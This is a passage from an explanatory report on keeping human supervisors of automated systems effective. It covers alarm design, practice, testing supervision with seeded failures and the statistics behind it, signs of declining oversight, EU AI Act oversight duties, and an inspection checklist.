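| | Sensitive alarm | Less sensitive alarm |
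|---|---|---|
| Failures detected | 10 | 8 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 50 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1% | 14% |
| Share of real alarms the supervisor acts on | 50% | 90% |
| Failures dealt with | 5 | 7.2 |

The less sensitive alarm detects fewer failures, but supervisors deal with more failures when they use it. This result depends on how often supervisors respond to each alarm, which the owner would have to measure. If supervisors acted on 80% of the real alarms from the sensitive system, they would deal with eight failures, and the sensitive alarm would be better.

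Requiring two sensors to agree can remove most false alarms while still detecting most failures. Suppose each sensor gives a false signal once every 10 hours, lasting one minute. If their errors are independent, two false signals will overlap only about once in 3,000 hours. If each sensor detects 95% of failures, both will detect about 90%. With one failure every 1,000 hours, there would be about 2.7 real alarms for each false one. The benefit is much smaller if the same fog or software error affects both sensors.

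Delaying the alarm can also prevent false alarms, because brief errors may correct themselves. But the delay uses up part of the time budget, as Uber's one-second delay did in Tempe. A long delay makes more sense in a cold store that takes hours to warm up.

### Regular manual practice

Regular practice helps supervisors keep the skills they need to respond to a real alarm, and it can make a quiet job less boring. Practice is safest when there is time to recover from a mistake, such as during cruise in an aircraft.

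Practising on the real system causes extra losses if people make more mistakes than the automation. Suppose manual operation causes a minor loss every 500 hours and the automation causes one every 5,000. If ten supervisors each practise for two hours a month, they run the system by hand for 240 hours a year and cause about 0.43 extra losses, or roughly one every two years. That would be worthwhile if the practice prevented one serious accident in ten years, but not if the supervisors practised only what they already did well.

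Practice should therefore concentrate on skills that people are likely to lose, such as navigation and diagnosis, which the airline pilots in Casner's study found harder than flying by hand. These are better practised in a simulator, where the instructor can make an instrument fail without endangering anyone. Practice on the real system still helps people learn how it normally behaves, which a simulator may reproduce imperfectly.

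Practice can also improve vigilance, although Cabrall and colleagues cite research in which the benefits were less apparent in older people, who are often expected to gain the most from automated cars. They also cite a simulator study in which virtual points encouraged drivers to cooperate with one another. Points might also encourage drivers to watch the road, but a driver could earn them by looking in the right direction without noticing a hazard.

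### Choosing a remedy

Some remedies make other problems worse. Asking supervisors questions helps when little is happening, but it adds work when they are busy. A camera that sounds an alert every time the driver glances away from the road produces more false alarms. An owner should find out which fault causes most of the problems before adding a remedy. Records of when supervisors looked at the system, what they were doing and how they responded to alarms can help distinguish the faults below.

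| Fault | Remedy | Evidence | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People cannot do the supervisory job well | Remove the role | Signs of complacency in drivers using Autopilot | Harm from manual control while waiting for better automation |
| Too little to do | Leave part of the task with the person | Pilots monitored faster but steered less accurately in short trials | The remaining work becomes a habit |
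| Long absences from the task | Reminders | No overall benefit for nine students | Interrupting people who are paying attention |
| Poor grasp of the situation | Questions during quiet periods | A smaller jump in workload, but no clear gain in safety, for eight participants | Distraction |
| Looking away from the road | Eye or hand monitoring | A camera can detect looking away, but a slow alert comes too late | Needless alerts, or false reassurance |
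| Attention that fades during a watch | Breaks and rotation | Alternating with rest kept detection steady in Mackworth's experiment | More handovers and higher wages |
| Workload that swings between extremes | Adaptive automation, with consent where time allows | A generally favourable review; 24 aviators understood more with voluntary handoff | Badly chosen triggers and less checking |
| Unclear state or intention | Displays of limits and planned actions | Benefits in driving simulators; conflicting results for the Army panel | Less time to look at the system itself |
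| Supervisors who ignore alarms | Fewer false alarms | Calculations that depend on how people respond | Missing real failures |
| Fading skill | Manual practice and simulated failures | Pilots kept their manual skills better than their navigation and diagnosis | Mistakes during practice on the real system |

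## Testing whether the supervision works

A remedy for boredom or ignored alarms is worth keeping only if supervisors then handle more of the failures that occur. Workload ratings and eye-tracking records can't show that, and real failures are usually too rare to give a useful count. The system's owner can instead insert known faults, called seeded failures, and record how the supervisor responds to each one. The owner should do this before the system goes into service and repeat parts of the test for as long as the system runs.

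### Running an acceptance test

The owner first lists the failures the supervisor must catch, with the signs and time budget for each. The list below is an invented example for a chemical plant like the one in the earlier takeover example.

| Failure | What the supervisor can see | Time budget | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling pump stops | Alarm | 16 minutes | Start the second pump |
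| Level gauge sticks at a normal reading | No alarm; the level stays the same while the tank fills | 40 minutes | Use the second gauge and close the inlet |
| Valve leaks slowly | No alarm; pressure drifts down | 3 hours | Isolate the valve |
| Alarm system stops working | No alarm; a status light goes out | 15 minutes | Check the readings by hand and call an engineer |

The list should include failures that raise no alarm, because otherwise the test mostly checks whether the alarms work. The list should also include a few faults that are not in the manual, chosen by someone outside the design team. Owners often keep a supervisor partly to handle problems the designers did not foresee, and drills from the training course are poor evidence that the supervisor can do so.

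The owner should test the people who will do the job, including night crews and new staff, rather than experts who helped develop the system, as the commanders of DARPA's robot swarm did. Each session should last as long as a real watch and include the usual phone calls and quiet hours, because a fault is much easier to catch ten minutes into a special test than seven hours into a night shift.

Staff should know that the owner introduces test failures, but not when one will come or what it will be. In a running plant, the tester can change a reading on the supervisor's display without changing the process itself. A second person then has to watch the true readings and end the test if a real fault appears or the supervisor is about to do something harmful. If nobody can make a failure harmless, as with a car that does not detect a pedestrian, the test should be run in a simulator or on a closed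 track.

For each failure, the tester records whether the supervisor noticed it, when they responded and whether the response was correct. Only a correct response within the time budget counts as a catch. The tester also has to record interventions when nothing was wrong, since a supervisor who shut down the plant at every minor fluctuation would otherwise get a perfect score.

### How many failures to seed

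Suppose that supervisors catch all 59 of 59 seeded failures. If their true detection rate were 95%, the chance of this result would be

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048.

The chance would be even smaller with a lower true rate, so a crew that catches fewer than 95% of failures would pass this test less than 5% of the time. This is what it means to say the result supports a detection rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence.

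One miss weakens the result considerably. With a true rate of 95%, the chance of missing at most one failure in 59 is

0.95⁵⁹ + 59 × 0.05 × 0.95⁵⁸ ≈ 0.048 + 0.151 = 0.199.

With 58 catches out of 59, the owner can now be only 80% confident that supervisors catch at least 95% of failures. If the owner still wants 95% confidence, the result supports a detection rate of only about 92%.

The table gives the number of failures the owner has to seed to support each rate with 95% confidence.

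| Detection rate to support | If supervisors miss none | If they miss one | If they miss two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

High standards take many trials to verify. Showing with 95% confidence that at least 99 in 100 supervisors begin the right action within four seconds of an alarm takes 299 trials without a failure.

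A short test will also reject many good crews. A crew that catches 99% of failures has only a 55% chance of catching 59 in a row, but an 87% chance of passing if the owner seeds 124 failures and allows two misses. The owner has to choose the plan beforehand, because extending a test after a disappointing result makes it easier to pass. If an owner plans 59 failures and adds another 34 whenever there is one miss, a crew that catches 95% of failures passes about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

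The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and represent the failures that matter. If one alert person catches the same pump fault 59 times, that is almost no evidence of how well their colleagues would do or how often anyone would catch a stuck gauge. If supervisors catch all of 50 easy failures and nine hard ones, the results support a detection rate of only about 72% for the hard ones. An owner mainly worried about hard failures has to seed more of them.

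### Why frequent seeding flatters the result

People look harder for something they expect to find. If a plant has one real failure in every 100 watches and the owner seeds one in every watch, supervisors meet failures about a hundred times as often as they normally would. They may also learn from each one, as the programmers in the silent-defect experiment seem to have done between rounds.

Spreading the 59 failures over 590 watches, at random times, reduces the problem. With ten supervisors who each work 20 watches a month, this takes about three months, and each person gets about six seeded failures. They still see failures roughly ten times as often as usual, but matching the real rate would take two and a half years. The longer test also gives a better estimate of how often supervisors intervene needlessly. If they never do so in 590 eight-hour watches, the owner can be 95% confident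 that needless interventions happen no more often than about once in 1,600 hours.

The owner can test how much expecting failures affects whether supervisors notice them by seeding failures often for some crews and seldom for others of similar experience. If supervisors miss one in 59 failures at the higher rate and nine in 59 at the lower rate, they will probably do even worse when failures are as rare as in ordinary operation. The owner should then report the lower-rate result and say that it is probably still too favourable.

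An owner can also seed failures permanently at the rate used in the test. People then work under the same conditions as in the test, which makes the result more realistic, and the failures may help them stay alert. But if the owner stops seeding to save money, the test result no longer applies.

Supervision needs to be tested again after any change that could affect detection, such as new software, a new display, longer shifts or more systems per person. A quick check with 14 failures can reveal a large decline, but catching all 14 supports only a detection rate of at least 80%. A company that updates its software agents every month may never collect 59 results for one version. It can combine results from several versions only if it has good reason to think the updates did not make errors harder to spot.

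### Signs of decline between tests

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who rely on AI agents gradually lose the skills and attention needed to check the agents' work. Some of their evidence is indirect. For example, they cite early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is a different task from supervising an agent. Still, their advice to keep measuring the quality of supervision makes sense even if the decline is smaller than they fear.

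The first three signs below are based on their suggestions. Each has an innocent explanation too.

| Sign | What else could explain it |
|---|---|
| Review time falls while approvals stay constant | Reviewers have had more practice, or the work has become simpler |
| Complex work gets no more review time than simple work | The company measures complexity badly |
| Reviewers request less information, even when the stakes rise | A better display already shows what they need |
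| Queues grow longer | The same staff receive more requests |
| More alerts go unanswered | More of the alerts are false |
| Interventions fall but faults do not | Supervisors leave minor faults for others to fix |

Checking for the last sign requires a count of faults from a source other than the supervisors. Suppose supervisors correct 20 faults a month and customers find another 2. A year later, supervisors correct 8 a month and customers find 14. The total is still 22, but the supervisors' share has fallen from 91% to 36%. A manager who looked only at the supervisors' log would think the system had improved.

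Seeded failures can help the owner choose between these explanations. If reviewers take half as long as before but catch as many seeded failures, they have probably become more efficient. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or retraining. A break is a sensible response to one miss at the end of a long shift, but if several people miss the same kind of error, the owner should look for a fault in the display or the training.

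Mitchell and colleagues warn that measuring supervisors closely is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers may reuse the data to judge performance. Reviewers who know that their manager checks their review time can leave each page open for longer. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less useful once people are judged by it. Owners can reduce this problem by keeping individual results out of pay decisions and relying more on detection than on time spent.

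### Tested measures and proposals

Some ways of supporting supervisors have been tested in an experiment, such as Mackworth's alternation of watching and rest. Mitchell and colleagues list proposals that they have not tested. One, tracking how often people accept advice as they tire, draws on research about alerts to clinicians. Another, tracking whether reviewers stop requesting information, is their own idea. Both could be useful, but their error rates are unknown, so a change in either measure is a reason to test the supervision rather than proof that it has failed.

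*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) provides a framework that can help an owner find out why a supervisor missed a failure. The owner checks whether the supervisor had the right information, noticed the relevant part, interpreted it correctly, was able to act, and had an action available that would work. With the stuck level gauge, a supervisor who had no second gauge lacked information, while one who saw the two gauges disagree and trusted the wrong one misinterpreted the readings. Installing another gauge would help only the first supervisor.

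The researchers turned the framework into a template for documenting who oversees what, and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two designated overseers might each leave responsibility to the other. This is good evidence that the template can expose gaps in a plan, but they did not measure whether supervisors caught more errors afterwards.

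Another proposal would adjust the amount of review to how busy the person is. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) describes how this could work for a submarine technician who tracks other vessels and also receives security alerts from a network of nearly a thousand devices. The software would estimate the technician's load from the submarine's own data. More than 15 vessels nearby, or three manoeuvres in an hour, would count as high load. When load was high, the software would handle more low-value alerts itself and show the technician only the most important ones.

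This would estimate the technician's workload only indirectly. On a quiet night the estimate would be low even if the technician had hardly slept, so the software could send more alerts to someone too tired to judge them well. Conklin and colleagues' central claim is that such data can predict how well people review alerts, but they call this a hypothesis rather than a result.

They recognise that hiding alerts could be dangerous, so their design estimates the risk of an attack separately, saves every alert the software handled so that it can be audited later, and sometimes requires a person to review alerts the software would otherwise have handled. A test of this design has to include the alerts the technician never sees. If the software withholds the alerts for 10 of 100 seeded attacks and the technician catches 81 of the other 90, the technician's detection rate is 90%, but the rate for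 the technician and software together is 81%.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law will require human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the National Law Review, these include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

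- understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and deal with anomalies;
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a system's output, which is called automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

Providers must build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or both. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule has exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

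These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them. The Council of the EU's statement *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for the amendment. The Commission's text, which incorporates the amendment, marks no change to the wording of Article 14.

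Article 14 does not set a minimum detection rate, a response time or a limit on how long a watch can last. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is hard to define when oversight is effective or when people recognise automation bias. A quiz is a weak test, because a supervisor can define automation bias and still approve a wrong result. An inspector would learn more by planting wrong recommendations and counting how many the supervisor accepts. The law does not prescribe this test, but the results would give direct evidence of several of the abilities listed in Article 14.

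### Why naming a supervisor is not enough

The European Commission's *Article 26*, as it stood before the July amendment, requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, reports that teams often point to an organisation chart and assume this is enough. A chart shows who will be held responsible, but that person may be asleep, lack permission to stop the system or have no way to tell when it is wrong.

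*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises four necessary conditions for an effective overseer, drawn from earlier work by Sterz and others. The person needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own actions, and the intention to do the job properly. The Patriot crews could authorise or stop a shot but had little independent evidence about the target. The Tempe operator could brake but was looking at her phone.

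A supervisor also needs time. Faas and colleagues ran workshops in which participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. An employer who set the same task could truthfully name a qualified overseer for every grade, even though nobody had time to read the answers properly.

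Incentives can also undermine a supervisor. Someone with full authority to stop a production line still has a reason to delay if stopping it means missing a target. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the overseer not be someone who benefits from approving the result.

An inspector can test much of this in a few minutes by arriving without notice, finding the named person and asking them to show how they would stop the system. The demonstration should use a simulator or take place when a stop is safe. It may reveal that the password has expired, or that only a day-shift manager can approve a shutdown. A successful demonstration shows that the person can act when told to. The inspector still needs the results of seeded failures to know whether that person would notice a problem without prompting.

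### Inspection checklist

| Question | Evidence to request |
|---|---|
| Which failures must the supervisor catch, and how quickly? | A list with time budgets, including failures without alarms |
| What happens if nobody responds? | A demonstration of the safe fallback state |
| Who is supervising now, and who covers nights and breaks? | The rota, compared with who is at the post |
| Can that person stop or override the system? | A timed demonstration without notice |
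| Can they tell when the system is wrong? | A source of information that does not depend on the faulty part |
| Do they have time to intervene? | Workload in the busiest period, not the shift average |
| Would stopping the system cost them anything? | Production targets and bonus rules |
| Did the owner test ordinary staff for full watches? | Test records showing jobs, shifts and hours on duty |
| How many failures did they handle correctly and in time? | Catches and misses for each kind of failure |
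| How much did the test raise the failure rate? | The seeding schedule and the record of real failures |
| How often did they intervene needlessly? | A log of false interventions and any harm they caused |
| What has changed since the last test? | Dates of changes to software, displays, workload and staffing |
| Is supervision declining? | Monthly review times, queues, unanswered alerts and interventions, with a separate count of faults |
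| What did the owner do about the last missed failure? | The cause, the remedy and the result of a repeat test |
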